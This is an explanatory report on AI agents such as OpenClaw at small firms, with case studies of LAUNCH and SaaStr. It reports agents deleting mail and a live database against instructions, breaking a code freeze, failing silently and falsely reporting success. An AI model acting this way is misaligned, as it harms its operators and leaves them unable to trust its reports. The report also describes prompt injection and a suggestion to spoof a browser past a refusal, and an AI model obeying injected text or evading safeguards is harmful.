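# AI agents that do research and administration for small media and venture firms, and the risks their operators report

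## What an AI agent is and how a small firm sets one up

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, works towards a goal by choosing a series of actions and carrying them out with other software. A chatbot asked about a start-up writes a few paragraphs, while an agent can open the company's website, search for its founders, enter the findings in a database and email a colleague. An agent's operator is the person or firm that sets it up, gives it access to accounts and is responsible for what it does.

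Small media companies and venture firms (which invest other people's money in young companies) started using agents early. Their agents book podcast guests, prepare briefings, screen funding applications and send invoices. Much of the public evidence on how well these agents work comes from their operators, many of whom sell agents, write about them for a living or invest in the companies that make them.

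### From AutoGPT to OpenClaw

The first AI agents to reach a wide public appeared in the spring of 2023. Toran Bruce Richards, who ran a software company in Edinburgh, published Auto-GPT on March 30. It ran OpenAI's GPT-4 model in a loop so the model could work through a task in many steps instead of answering once. At about the same time, Yohei Nakajima, a partner at the venture firm Untapped Capital, wrote a simpler agent called BabyAGI, named after the "artificial general intelligence" that AI companies hope to build. Kahn reported in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* (2023) that by mid-April people were using such programs to look for sales leads, research products and prepare for podcasts. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni told Kahn that the most immediate risk was accidentally running up a large bill from OpenAI.

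Nakajima, a venture investor, told Kahn that BabyAGI began when he noticed people using ChatGPT as a make-believe start-up co-founder and wondered whether GPT-4 could run an entire company. His first version only produced text, and other developers added the parts that did things online. The story that BabyAGI was an investor automating his own work is therefore only partly right, although Nakajima does have that interest. The notes to his interview on the podcast *AI & I* say he "sometimes works on automating his job as a venture capitalist", and in Every's *Building AI That Builds Itself* he attributes his tinkering to laziness and to asking how he can cut out whatever he dislikes doing.

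OpenClaw, which made agents popular well beyond software companies, is an agent framework, meaning the software around the model that runs its actions, stores its notes and connects it to other services. The developer Peter Steinberger started it in November 2025 as Warelay, a tool for relaying WhatsApp messages. The programmer Simon Willison, in *11 posts tagged “openclaw”*, traced the later names through the project's code history: Clawdis in December, Clawdbot in early January 2026, Moltbot on January 27 and OpenClaw three days later. Anthropic had objected that people could confuse "Clawdbot" with its own product, Claude. Steinberger then picked "Moltbot" because lobsters molt as they grow, according to Scientific American's *OpenClaw*, but soon found he didn't like the name.

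Willison (2026) noted that by mid-February the project had 196,000 stars (a kind of bookmark) on the code-sharing site GitHub, and that Steinberger was on his way to a job at OpenAI. A non-profit, the OpenClaw Foundation, now develops the software. OpenClaw's developers put out 106 releases in 230 days before they stopped to prepare version 2.0, which came out at the end of August 2026. A firm that installed OpenClaw in the winter was therefore relying on a program that changed every couple of days. Version 2.0 brought a simpler installation and work sessions that a team can share. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) also lists changes to memory, skills and security.

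### The parts of an agent and the loop that joins them

A language model only takes in and produces text. To do anything else, it needs tools, which are outside functions for tasks such as searching the web, sending an email or editing a database. OpenClaw has no model of its own, so the operator connects one, often Claude or ChatGPT, and in many set-ups pays for it by the token, a unit of text about as long as a short word. People send the agent instructions and receive its answers through a chat channel such as WhatsApp, Slack or Telegram.

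A run begins when a message arrives. The framework combines its own basic instructions, the operator's instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the conversation so far into one text, which it sends to the model. The model returns either an answer or a specific request to use a tool, such as a web search for a company's name. The framework checks that the request has the right form, carries it out and adds the result to the end of the text. It then sends the whole text back to the model, which returns another answer or tool request. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* describes this cycle in detail, and Nous Research's *Agent Loop Internals* describes much the same one for a rival framework, Hermes Agent. The loop normally ends when the model replies without requesting another tool. Otherwise it ends at a time limit, which in OpenClaw is 48 hours for each attempt by default, long enough for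 a badly framed request to run up costs.

The model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long run is about to fill the window, the framework replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary, which can omit details. Programmers call this compaction. The model retains nothing from a session after it closes.

Memory files are stored texts that the agent reads back later. In OpenClaw, they are ordinary files on the operator's disk. OpenClaw's *Memory overview* describes one file for the user's preferences, another for lasting facts and decisions, and a dated note for each day. A podcast producer's agent might note in these files that a host never records on Fridays. The file of lasting facts loads at the start of each session, but if it grows too long, the framework loads a shortened copy, and a rule in the missing part doesn't reach the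 model. The owner may not notice, because the file on disk is still complete.

A skill is an installable folder with a page of written instructions, and sometimes code, for doing a particular job. A venture firm could write one that explains how it screens pitches, which industries it avoids and what each column of its spreadsheet means. Operators can also use ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry, to install skills that strangers have written. Agents write skills for themselves, too. According to OpenClaw's *Creating skills*, these take effect at once, but the framework keeps the earlier versions so that a person can undo a change. Unless the operator checks these skills, the agent may be following instructions that no human has read.

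Scheduled jobs, which the agent starts by itself at set times, make it feel like a member of staff. OpenClaw's *Automation* gives examples such as a daily report at nine and an inbox check every half hour. Incoming email can also start a run. Installation creates a general check for anything that needs attention, which normally runs every 30 minutes without the operator asking for it. Each check uses the tokens of a full run of the loop. OpenClaw's *Personal assistant setup* suggests that new operators review these jobs and switch off the general check while they are still evaluating the agent.

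### A morning's pitch emails

Suppose a venture firm wants its agent to read new pitch emails at eight each morning, look up each company and add a row for it to a spreadsheet. The table lists the stages of this job. The right-hand column shows what the software used at each stage lets the agent change, which is usually much more than the job requires.

| Stage | What the agent can read | What it can change |
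|---|---|---|
| The scheduled job starts | The firm's instructions, the memory files, the pitch-screening skill | Files in its own workspace |
| It opens the new emails | Every message the login covers, with attached pitch decks | With full mailbox access, it can send, archive and delete mail |
| It looks up each company | Search results and any public web page | Online forms; with a logged-in browser, the accounts behind those logins |
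| It adds a row to the spreadsheet | The whole sheet, including rows about other companies | Any cell in the sheet |
| It posts a summary and saves notes | The record of the morning's run | The team's chat channel, and memory files that later runs will load |

The job only requires permission to read one folder of mail, search the web and add a row to the spreadsheet. But a mailbox login that allows reading tends to allow sending and deleting too, unless the operator picks a narrower one. The tools also stay available at every stage. While processing a pitch, the model could output a request to send an email or rewrite the spreadsheet, and the framework would carry it out unless someone had set a rule against it.

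The loop also runs more times than the table shows. The agent makes four tool requests for each pitch (open the email, search for the company, read its website, add the row), so twelve pitches take 48 requests. With one more request to list the new mail and one final reply, that makes 50 passes through the model, if the agent asks for one tool at a time. The model rereads the accumulated text on each pass, so the last pitch costs more to process than the first.

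Now suppose that one company's website fails to load. The model receives the error message and picks a next step. It may try again or look for a news article. It may also fill in the row from the pitch deck alone, which puts the founder's own revenue claims in a column that the partners assume has been checked. This is a silent failure, meaning that a step goes wrong but the agent carries on and reports nothing, or reports success. The framework may not catch it. OpenClaw adds its own warning about a failed tool only when the run would otherwise end with no reply, so if the model writes a summary that leaves out the broken website, OpenClaw adds no warning.

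### Choices at set-up

An operator first has to decide where the agent will run. The owner's everyday computer is the quickest option but the most exposed, since the agent may be able to reach whatever the owner has open or stored there. If that computer is a laptop, a job scheduled for the morning won't run while it is asleep. Many people bought a separate machine instead. Early in 2026 the popular choice was a Mac mini left running day and night, and TechRadar's *Best hardware options for deploying OpenClaw* lists it first. Some people switched later, including Krause, who recalls in *OpenClaw my automation setup* that he started on his main Mac and then bought another computer for the agent. The remaining option is a rented server, which stays on without anyone's help but can be reached from the internet, so the operator has to lock down remote access before installing anything.

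An agent can use its owner's accounts or have its own. With the owner's email and calendar, it is useful within minutes and the people it writes to see the owner's name, but it also sees everything the owner sees. In OpenClaw's set-up guide, the developers recommend a second phone number for the agent, because on a personal WhatsApp account it reads and may act on every message from a friend or a stranger. The same reasoning applies to email. An agent with its own address sees only what people send or forward to it, though it then takes some extra work to use the owner's calendar. For an agent that a whole company shares, OpenClaw's *Linux server* gives stricter advice. It recommends a dedicated machine or an isolated section of one, with accounts made for the purpose, and says the agent should never be signed in to anybody's personal Apple or Google account or password manager.

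A firm can run one agent for everything or several specialists. OpenClaw's *Multi-Agent Routing* explains that several agents can share one installation while each keeps its own files, logins and conversation history. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* gives the example of one agent that answers the owner's private messages and has access to the calendar, and another that handles a support channel and has access only to product documents. A venture firm could similarly give the agent that reads pitches from strangers no login for the investor records. Specialists take more upkeep because each has its own instructions to maintain, and work passed between them can get lost. Owners like a single agent because it can draw on information from the whole business, but this also means that one mistake can affect many parts of it.

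The last big choice is between a self-hosted framework and a managed product. OpenClaw and Hermes Agent are self-hosted, as are several smaller imitators. One of these, NanoClaw, had a core of only about 4,000 lines of code in February 2026, few enough for one person to read, and ran everything in isolated containers by default. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy singled it out for those reasons, in remarks that Willison reproduces. Self-hosting keeps the files on the firm's own machine and lets the firm change models. But the model company still receives the text of each email the model reads, unless the firm runs a model on its own hardware.

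The vendor of a managed product takes care of the underlying software. OpenAI announced one such product, ChatGPT Work, on July 9, 2026; Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, calls it very powerful and extraordinarily confusing. Anthropic added scheduled tasks to its Cowork product in February 2026, but at first they ran only while the computer was awake and the app was open. Anthropic's *Automate work with routines* describes routines, a feature of its programming agent Claude Code that runs on Anthropic's servers and continues when the user's laptop is shut. Anthropic's Claude Tag works in a firm's chat channels, and what it learns in a private channel is kept separate from the memory that everyone shares. A small firm that buys a managed product has less to install and fewer settings to get wrong, but it has to accept the vendor's limits.

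### Why small firms want agents, and what makes them targets

A podcast company or venture firm may have only a few people, who spend much of the week researching guests or founders, writing similar emails and copying facts from an inbox into a database. An agent can plausibly do all of that, and a founder can try one over a weekend without asking an IT department. Federico Viticci, the founder of the technology site MacStories, was an early enthusiast. Scientific American quotes him describing an agent on his Mac mini as the most fun and productive experience he had had with AI in a while.

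The features that make this work suitable for an agent also make the firm worth attacking. Venture firms and newsrooms have to open what strangers send, while most companies can tell their staff to be wary of unexpected attachments. A venture firm that ignored unknown senders would miss investments, and a newsroom would lose tips. Their inboxes also give access to pitch decks that founders shared in confidence, records of who has invested and how much, and, in a newsroom, perhaps the names of sources. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the ways an attacker can get in: chat messages, the web pages, documents and emails that an agent reads, skills from the public registry, and other people who share the installation. An agent that screens pitches uses most of these every day.

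The best-known attack is prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions contained in text it reads. It works because the model receives everything as one stream of text and cannot reliably distinguish its operator's instructions from a stranger's. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025), who coined the term "prompt injection", gives the example of an email telling the assistant that its owner wants his password-reset messages forwarded to a certain address and then deleted from the inbox. A pitch deck could carry the same request in a footnote. The model will not follow the instructions every time, because its response to the same text can vary, but an attacker can send as many emails as he likes.

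An attacker can use this weakness to steal data when an agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out, a combination Willison calls the lethal trifecta. The pitch-screening agent has all three as soon as someone connects the investor records, because it can read those records, reads mail from strangers and can send email. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft, but the last is harder to remove than it looks. An agent that can load a web page can pass information to whoever runs the page by including it in the address it requests. AI companies had quickly closed most such holes that researchers found in their products, Willison wrote, but they can't protect people who combine tools from different sources themselves, as a firm does when it assembles its own agent.

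An agent can also do damage without an attacker. A rogue action is a harmful or forbidden action that the agent takes on its own, and the AI researcher Summer Yue described one in February 2026. She had told her OpenClaw agent to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she agreed. This had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and by her account the summary dropped her instruction. The agent began deleting mail. She sent it several messages from her phone telling it to stop, but they had no effect, and she had to run to her Mac mini to stop it, according to her post, which Willison quotes.

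Yue's instruction existed only as text in a conversation. Saving it to a memory file would have made it last longer, but OpenClaw's memory can only record that an action needs approval, not enforce that rule. Enforcing it requires an approval gate, where the software itself stops the agent until a person agrees.

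## A venture and podcast firm's first weeks with agents

One of the fullest early accounts of agents in a small firm comes from LAUNCH, the investment firm of the podcaster Jason Calacanis. Its staff of about 20 run a $45 million fund for very young companies and produce several podcasts, including *This Week in Startups*. According to its website, more than 15,000 founders contact the firm each year, and the staff take introductory calls with 3,000 of them. On January 30, 2026, after about 72 hours of building with OpenClaw, Calacanis and his employees demonstrated the results in This Week in Startups' *AI Bots Take Over* (2026).

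They had put OpenClaw on a rented cloud machine and connected it to Claude Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model. LAUNCH paid for the agent to have its own accounts, as it would for an employee, on Google Docs, Slack (the firm's chat program) and Notion (where the firm keeps shared documents and databases). Calacanis calls the agents "replicants", after the artificial humans in the film *Blade Runner*.

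### Booking a podcast guest

Oliver Corzan, a producer in his first year at the firm, was preparing to launch a new show, *This Week in AI*, with three guests per episode. Calacanis estimated that 50 episodes would require 150 guests and about 450 invitations. Corzan called booking one of his most tedious jobs. He connected the agent to the guest database in Notion, which holds each person's email address, a sentence about their company and their assistant's details. He then spent a couple of days explaining to the agent how he books guests, and it saved his explanations as written procedures.

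The work began with a scheduled job at eight each morning. The agent searched the web and YouTube for people who were in the news or had appeared on other podcasts. It was supposed to compare them with the database and send Corzan five new names, each with a reason. On the day of the recording, one of the five was Deepak Pathak, who runs a robotics company. The agent's note called his company's latest funding round, $1.4 billion, the largest ever in AI robotics. Calacanis read this out and said it was incorrect, then decided a few seconds later it might be true.

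When Corzan liked a potential guest, he could tell the agent to invite them. The agent looked up an email address through LeadIQ, a contact-search company in which LAUNCH has invested. This saved him five or ten minutes. It then wrote the invitation from a template, took the available dates from the database, leaving out any that already had three guests, and created a calendar entry. The agent also built a Notion page for planning episodes and linked each booked guest to a research profile with the company's history, its competitors, recent news and the guest's earlier interviews. The profile also suggested provocative questions, though Calacanis wasn't sure they were any good.

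A week later Corzan showed a more developed version in the episode *We built OpenClaw Ultron to replace 20 people at our company* (2026). He had turned the procedure into a skill, and a memory file now held his preferences: no em dashes in emails, no direct competitors on the same episode and, for now, no venture capitalists on the new show. But he had decided against letting the agent run the whole process because, he said, he didn't trust the models to find a guest and go through the checklist without his confirmation. He wasn't sure that would change soon.

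### Attendance and the news digest

Everyone at LAUNCH posts a short plan in Slack each morning and a report each evening. A remote assistant used to spend about 20 minutes scrolling through the channel to find who hadn't posted and remind them. The agent took over this job, checking at noon and two o'clock and tagging Calacanis in its message. It needed some adjustment at first, but Corzan said the noon check on the day of the recording went perfectly. Calacanis mentioned $10 an hour as the price of such an assistant, so each check replaced a little over $3 of work.

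Lon Harris, the editorial director, had given the agent a harder job. The firm publishes a daily newsletter about 500 private companies, and he or a colleague had to search technology sites for stories about them, checking the list whenever they couldn't remember whether a company was on it. Harris gave the agent the list and his preferred sites, and it sent him a digest of the past 24 hours' news at nine and two each day. It also identified five or six companies that no longer belonged on the list because they had gone public, and Harris updated the list himself.

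### How much time the agents saved

Some of the figures that staff gave for these jobs describe work the agent had done, while others are guesses about the following week or month.

| Task | Before | With AI | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking guests | 20 to 30 hours a week, rounded to 25 | 15 hours a week | Forecast for the following week |
| Researching one guest | About two hours | 40 to 50 percent less | Harris's estimate, from using Claude with a long prompt |
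| News digest | 45 to 60 minutes | Three minutes | Harris's report after a few days at most |
| All of Corzan's podcast production | 30 hours a week | About 12 hours a week | Forecast on February 6 for a month later |

Calacanis emphasized the booking forecast most, presenting it as a 40 percent saving "in week one", but Corzan had barely begun to send invitations through the agent. When Calacanis asked him what share of the work he had already handed over, Corzan gave no figure and said he had got more done than usual even while setting up the agent.

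Harris's estimate for guest research has a different problem. It describes the effect of a long research prompt, not really of an agent. Calacanis had written the prompt for Claude before his staff installed OpenClaw. Claude did the first half of the work, searching and reading, and Harris still did the second, pulling out what mattered and writing the questions. The agent only saved someone from pasting the prompt into Claude and the answer into Notion.

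The digest is the best-supported saving because Harris used it every day and could compare it with work he knew well. He didn't say how many relevant stories it missed, and someone who spends three minutes reading a digest can't easily find out.

The setting also matters, because employees were giving these numbers to their boss, on his show, about a project he clearly loved. Later in the episode, he told listeners that even a modest gain would make it "worth firing everybody who doesn't embrace it".

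### What the agents cost

On the second day of building, LAUNCH spent between $200 and $300 on Claude, with two or three people using two or three agents. Calacanis calculated on air that at $300 a day, the bill would be $9,000 a month, or $108,000 a year. He supposed that if all 20 employees did the same, it would rise tenfold to $3,000 a day, or $1.08 million a year.

Lukas Durand, who works on the investment team and had set up much of the system, said the firm had used about 330 million tokens so far. If the same $300 paid for those tokens, the firm was paying roughly 90 cents per million. Claw Times, a site that collects OpenClaw news, carries another company's estimate that $300 buys only 60 million tokens, at $5 per million. Both figures could be right, because Anthropic charges much less for text its servers have recently processed, and that is most of what an agent sends. A firm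 with long conversations can therefore use a very large number of tokens at a low average price.

If the booking forecast came true and saved ten hours a week, and the digest saved another four, the agents would save about $420 worth of work a week. That assumes $30 an hour, the top of the $20 to $30 range Calacanis gave for the pay of someone just out of school. At $300 a day the agents would cost $2,100 a week, so on these numbers the firm was losing money. However, the estimate leaves out the other things the agents did, and the first days of building use more tokens than routine work.

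Calacanis later gave other figures. On the *All-In* podcast in February, in a remark quoted by Claw Times, he said the firm had hit $300 a day "per agent", which would make the total two or three times his January figure. Trabucchi, in the Italian newspaper *Il Sole 24 Ore*, describes the $300 as the whole organisation's daily spending. In *OpenClaw & The Great Hiring Hiatus*, an essay from about the middle of February, Calacanis wrote that "the replicants" use $1,000 in tokens a month. That is $33 a day, a ninth of the January rate, and about $230 a week. At that price, the same 14 hours would be worth more than the agents cost.

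He doesn't explain the drop. Durand had said in January that he would send simpler tasks to cheaper models, which might account for much of it. The firm also planned to run some models on its own hardware, which would replace some of its model fees with the cost of buying computers. A Mac Studio, a desktop computer with enough memory for large models, cost about $10,000 in the configuration they wanted, and Calacanis talked of buying three. Saving $300 a day would cover the $30,000 in 100 days, if the free models running on the machines could do the work Claude was doing. On February 23 he was still waiting for the machines to arrive.

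### What went wrong

Corzan thought all five of that morning's guest suggestions were good, partly because he had already thought of some of them himself. At least one, Pathak, was already on his list, though the agent was supposed to send only new names. Corzan explained that the agent sometimes fails to connect to the database, and when that happens it "won't tell you" and carries on with the task. He caught this silent failure only because he knew his own list.

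The agent also lost instructions. Corzan would talk to it for five to 30 minutes and then find that it no longer took account of what he had just told it. He worked out that the conversation had outgrown the context window and started putting procedures into files, which helped, but not reliably. Later in the programme he said he had told it about one task some ten times, and had told it to save the instruction to memory, but it still didn't get the task right.

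Harris's digest treated press releases as news stories, drew on poor sources and left out some of the links. He corrected the instructions and the results improved. When Calacanis told his two agents to teach each other what they had learned, one wrote that Gmail "wasn't actually set up", only the calendar, and that this could have been embarrassing if it had promised to send emails.

The agent also refused to open a Reddit account, which Calacanis wanted for research. It replied that this would break Reddit's terms of service and be unethical. Durand thought the restriction came from the model rather than from OpenClaw, and Calacanis guessed that Anthropic didn't want people using Claude to fill Reddit with fake accounts. Calacanis found the refusal frustrating, but Reddit's owners presumably would not, and a firm that wants an agent to respect limits can hardly count it as a malfunction.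 By late February he was recommending that people get around such blocks by running the agent on a desktop computer, where it can use a website through an ordinary browser window and "kind of spoof it".

More faults turned up in the second week. The first guest Corzan invited through the agent was Alex Cheema, the founder of Exo Labs, whose software runs AI models on linked Macs. The invitation had the wrong subject line and "some weird stuff" in the message. Cheema did not know that a program had written to him until a friend sent him another podcast on which Calacanis talked about it. Corzan had also set up a job that examined the agent's files before dawn and sent him five proposed improvements. It reported that standard time and daylight time were mixed up in the guest calendar, and that some scheduled jobs were skipping days. He told the agent to fix the scheduler, and it changed the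 files.

In that last episode, the agent found a fault that might have gone unnoticed for weeks, because a job that doesn't run produces no output. But the check was itself a scheduled job on the same faulty scheduler, so it could have failed to run too.

### Calacanis's claims in February

Two or three weeks after the first episode, Calacanis wrote in his essay that the firm had handed about 20 percent of its tasks to OpenClaw in 20 days. He also wrote that "the replicants don't make mistakes". That is untrue by his own employees' accounts, and Corzan and Harris had told him directly about most of the errors above. In the same essay, he tells readers that if the agent orders the wrong lunch, the fault is theirs for giving it the password.

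The 20 percent is harder to test because he doesn't say what he counted. On February 6 he estimated that the firm's 20 jobs involved between 100 and 200 skills. Corzan said he had eight or nine tasks working or under construction, which is 4 to 9 percent of that total. At that pace, Corzan would have had 16 to 18 by the twentieth day, and a second agent was doing work for the investment team that the programme hardly described, so 20 percent isn't absurd. But it requires using the low estimate of the total and counting unfinished tasks as done.

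Use within the firm was still narrow. In *Does Clawdbot (OpenClaw) Need Eyes?*, the February 9, 2026 episode of This Week in Startups, Calacanis said that three or perhaps four of his 20 people had started using the tool. On *All-In*, he put the agents' share at "maybe, 10 or 20%". Trabucchi understood this as a share of one developer's work, which is much less than a fifth of a whole company's.

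His forecasts also varied. In the essay, he predicted that efficiency would rise by at least 10 percent a month. On February 23 he spoke of automating 10 percent of the firm's work each week, then in the next sentence said 5 percent. He also predicted in the essay that the firm would make no new hires for a year or two, but in advertisements he read for LinkedIn's recruiting service that month, he described the firm's search for video editors.

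Calacanis has a financial interest in the success of these agents. His essay ends by inviting founders of OpenClaw-related companies to write to LAUNCH for investment. According to the published summary of the February 9 episode, the firm announced $1.5 million for such start-ups. He told Cheema on air that he might want a share of Exo Labs, minutes after asking him for advice on buying hardware, and made a similar offer to Matt Van Horn, who had written one of the firm's favourite skills. He was also selling tickets to an OpenClaw event in March. His podcast, This Week in Startups, carries advertising and lists Crusoe Cloud, which rents out computing power for AI, among the sponsors of its February 6 episode.

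The account still has some value, because the programme includes the bad invitation and the forgotten instructions, which someone who only wanted to promote OpenClaw would have cut. The specific stories from Corzan and Harris deserve more weight than the percentages, which mostly come from Calacanis or from answers to his questions.

### Precautions and Rahul Sood's warning

The staff knew about prompt injection from the start, and Durand explained it to listeners before showing them anything else. LAUNCH kept its agents out of employees' personal accounts, limited which people could reach which data through them, and was testing email with a separate account. Calacanis had briefly installed OpenClaw on his own computer, then reconsidered and removed it. He said the firm's system was in "read only mode", but at least part of it could write, since it was creating Notion pages and posting in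 Slack. A little later he said, more plausibly, that it lacked permission to write to many things.

Corzan, who doesn't write code, asked Claude whether each new connection made sense and was safe. A model can catch an obvious mistake this way, such as a password stored in the wrong place. But the precaution was weaker than it sounded, because an attacker would try to mislead the same model.

In the second half of the programme Calacanis brought on Rahul Sood, who runs the AI software company Irreverent Labs and used to head Microsoft's venture arm. Sood predicted that a person using these tools would be at least a hundred times more productive within three months, but his own agent had no access to his email or calendar. It had read-only access to one code repository, which it checked for security problems overnight. He advised listeners to start with one task, run the agent on an isolated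 machine and be wary of skills from strangers, citing a new Cisco analysis that had found vulnerabilities in 26 percent of them.

Calacanis had a much larger plan for a "backup CEO", an agent that would read every Slack message and Notion edit and tell him at any moment what his company was doing. Durand said this was possible, and that the firm could also use old accounts to recreate employees who had left. Sood, who had heard this part of the conversation, said he was "a little worried for you on that one". He said such an agent would hold material so private that Calacanis wouldn't want anyone to see it, and that intruders would stay hidden and collect information until they had enough to do serious harm.

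He compared using the agent to hiring an administrator who lives outside the city, or even abroad, and handing over the owner's email, passwords and everything else on the computer on the first day, which no sensible person would do. Calacanis called this a really good analogy and added that an employer might give a new assistant a payment card with a $500 monthly limit, then allow more as trust grew.

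The comparison is useful for deciding what to hand over, but it overstates the agent's judgment in one respect. A new assistant will normally know that a stranger emailing to ask for the investor list isn't the boss, but a model can't be relied on to notice. Cheema said on the programme a week later that he knew of no good defence. A year of good work is therefore weaker evidence for trusting an agent than for trusting a person. It shows that the agent handles ordinary mail well, but is little guide to how it will respond to a hostile message.

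### One agent for the whole company

By February 6 the plan was called Ultron, after the robot villain in Marvel comics. Calacanis wanted a single agent that could do part of each of the 20 people's jobs. He said he wanted to take away their chores so they could spend more time with founders and guests. This Week in Startups announced on its website that the firm had given its agents "the keys to all of our systems". The firm still had two separate agents, one for investment and one for production.

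The firm had disagreed from the beginning about whether to use one agent or several. Durand found that agents worked most coherently when each had its own set of tasks. Calacanis had asked the agents themselves, and they answered that a single agent would be cheaper and keep all its knowledge in one place, but would also be a single point of failure. He leaned towards one because he wanted the podcast and investment sides to share what they knew.

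He described his most extensive use of an agent in This Week in Startups' *Kill Your Startup's Knowledge Chaos with OpenClaw* (2026), recorded on February 23. He had given it access to the whole company's Notion, Slack and Google Docs, and said, "There is nothing in a silo." Every four hours it summarised his email and told him what to do. It could show him the last ten Notion pages anyone had edited, including, he said, pages that might be private or that he didn't know existed. Over the weekend it had messaged everyone on the team to ask what was blocking their work. He next wanted it to coach them, using the scores that founders give after a call with the firm, and thought employees would take criticism better from software than from him.

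This was close to what Sood had warned against three and a half weeks earlier. In January Calacanis had talked about keeping the agent away from salaries, personnel files and legal documents. Now it had company data, outsiders' mail and a way to send messages, which together make up the lethal trifecta. He didn't say which limits remained, if any.

The demonstration was a small example of the risk. Calacanis wanted to show the email summary on screen without revealing which companies LAUNCH was investing in, so he told the agent to replace company names with colours and people's names with animals. Viewers saw a message from a moose at Moose Consulting about a company called Cobalt. This seems to have worked, but the deal list stayed private only because the agent followed the instruction, and Corzan had complained a few weeks earlier that it didn't always follow instructions.

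In the same episode, Calacanis dropped the idea of a single agent and said he expected to need about five, each with a speciality and two or three employees in charge of it. His reasons were speed and memory, since he didn't want one huge agent to slow to a halt. He didn't mention security. Whether five agents would be safer than one depends on what each can access, and he was still promising total transparency across the company. His co-host, Alex Wilhelm, liked the vision but said it relied on nearly superhuman models, or on experts writing very good skills for them, and that a lot of work remained.

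It is unclear what became of Ultron after the spring. No statement from LAUNCH about its results in the second half of 2026 has come to light, although Calacanis talks about his firm on air so often that he may well have made one. Corzan forecast that he would hand over 60 percent of his production work by early March, but there is no published figure to check this against. Franzen (2026) reports in *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding* that interest in OpenClaw peaked in March and had cooled substantially by the end of August. The new version gave companies separate permissions for different roles, approval controls and a record of what agents had done. LAUNCH had not waited for these features before opening its whole company to an agent in February.

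## What went wrong at a media company running twenty agents

SaaStr runs conferences and publishes articles and podcasts for people who sell software to businesses. Two of its best salespeople quit during its main event in May 2025, and SaaStr turned to agents instead of hiring replacements. By the end of that year it had more than 20 agents. The number later rose to nearly 30 before SaaStr cut it back towards 20. The staff work with about six of the agents every day. About three people work there full time, compared with roughly 20 at LAUNCH.

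The founder, Jason Lemkin, is also the only partner of SaaStr Fund, a venture business that manages $200 million, according to SaaStr. He and Amelia Lerutte, the chief AI officer, discuss their agents in articles and on a weekly show, and describe many of the failures in detail. Almost everything known about these agents in 2026 comes from them. Outside reporters also covered the company's first serious failure, in July 2025.

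### The deleted database

Lemkin was testing Replit, whose agent writes and runs software from requests in plain English, a practice known as vibe coding. He wanted an app for SaaStr's community. By the eighth day he was complaining of unrequested changes, overwritten code and made-up data, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. He declared a code freeze, meaning nothing in the program should change. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters, all about changes to the code.

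On July 18 Lemkin posted that the agent had deleted the app's live database during the freeze. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* gives the technical steps from his screenshots. The agent reported that the database appeared empty. Without asking him, it then ran "db:push", a command that normally changes a database's structure to fit the program. Afterwards it told Lemkin that it had wiped records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies. SaaStr repeats those figures and Fortune (2025) rounds them, but they all come from the agent's statement.

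The agent had already falsely reported that almost all the app's systems were working. It then told Lemkin that recovery was impossible because it had destroyed every earlier version, but a backup existed and he got the data back. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's own documentation on backups, so it had nothing to base the answer on. It also wrote that it had destroyed "months of work", although the app was nine days old.

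Many reports repeated the agent's explanation that it had "panicked". Radar's *Your AI Agent Isn’t a Static Artifact. It’s Growing Up* warns against treating this as evidence of the cause, because a model asked why it did something generates a plausible answer. The same caution applies to every explanation SaaStr's agents have given since.

The news reports mostly relied on Lemkin's posts, so they don't confirm one another. The best confirmation came from Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, who wrote that the agent had deleted production data and that this was unacceptable. The damage was limited, though. Lemkin said the data was real but the app was a demo, and that he had lost about 100 hours of work. The Stack was less sympathetic to Lemkin, pointing out that Replit's beginner's guide described the rollback feature and that he had not published his full instructions to the agent.

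Two weaknesses in the set-up made the deletion possible. The freeze was written in the conversation and in a file of instructions, but no software enforced it. Replit also used one database for previewing, testing and running the live app, so a command given during development acted on the real records. Masad announced separate databases within days, and Replit's documentation now describes development and production databases that run on different systems. Masad also promised better rollback and a planning mode in which the agent changes nothing. SaaStr welcomed these changes but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze. In a post that the AI Incident Database quotes, Lemkin wrote that the agent had broken the freeze again seconds after he complained about it.

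Lemkin told Fortune he had learned to challenge such statements from an agent. He kept using Replit, and that November SaaStr rebuilt its conference website on the platform. The site later became one of the company's main agents.

### What the agents do

SaaStr built three of its main agents itself and buys most of the others from software companies. 10K started in January 2026 as a dashboard of sales figures, and QBee started as a tool for tracking sponsors' tasks. The table is based on SaaStr's description from about mid-2026.

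| Agent | Main work | What SaaStr keeps out of its hands |
|---|---|---|
| 10K | Revenue forecasts, the newsletter, advertising, invoices and payment reminders | A person clicks to publish ads and newsletter audiences |
| Annie | Conference website, agenda, attendee emails, parking passes | The main database of about 450,000 people |
| QBee | Collecting material from about 150 sponsors and answering their questions | Relationships with the biggest sponsors |
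| Amelia AI, on Qualified | Chatting with website visitors, booking sales meetings, applying set discounts | Buyers who are ready to sign |
| Agentforce | Emailing people whom the sales staff never followed up | Everything else |
| Artisan | Emailing past sponsors, customers and attendees | Choosing whom to contact |
| Monaco | Finding and emailing companies that resemble past sponsors | Nothing specific; staff supplied the first list of past deals |

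The agents do a great deal without a person's approval, although advertisements still require it. When a customer signs a contract, 10K marks the deal as won in Salesforce, the firm's customer database, then creates the invoice, sends it and chases the payment. SaaStr (2026) defends this kind of split on the grounds that some mistakes are easier to undo than others. Money wired to the wrong account may be lost for good, while a wrong invoice is a nuisance but can be corrected.

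### Two requests about a brunch

A mass email can't be undone either. In May 2026, five minutes before going on stage at their own conference, Lemkin and Lerutte remembered a brunch they had forgotten to promote. They asked 10K to invite more than 1,000 founders and investors. It assembled the list and noticed that it had confused Lightfield, a software company, with Lightspeed, a venture firm. It worked out how to use an unfamiliar bulk-email service and asked for approval. Then it sent the invitation from an address SaaStr had banned for years. SaaStr elsewhere puts the number of recipients at 1,500.

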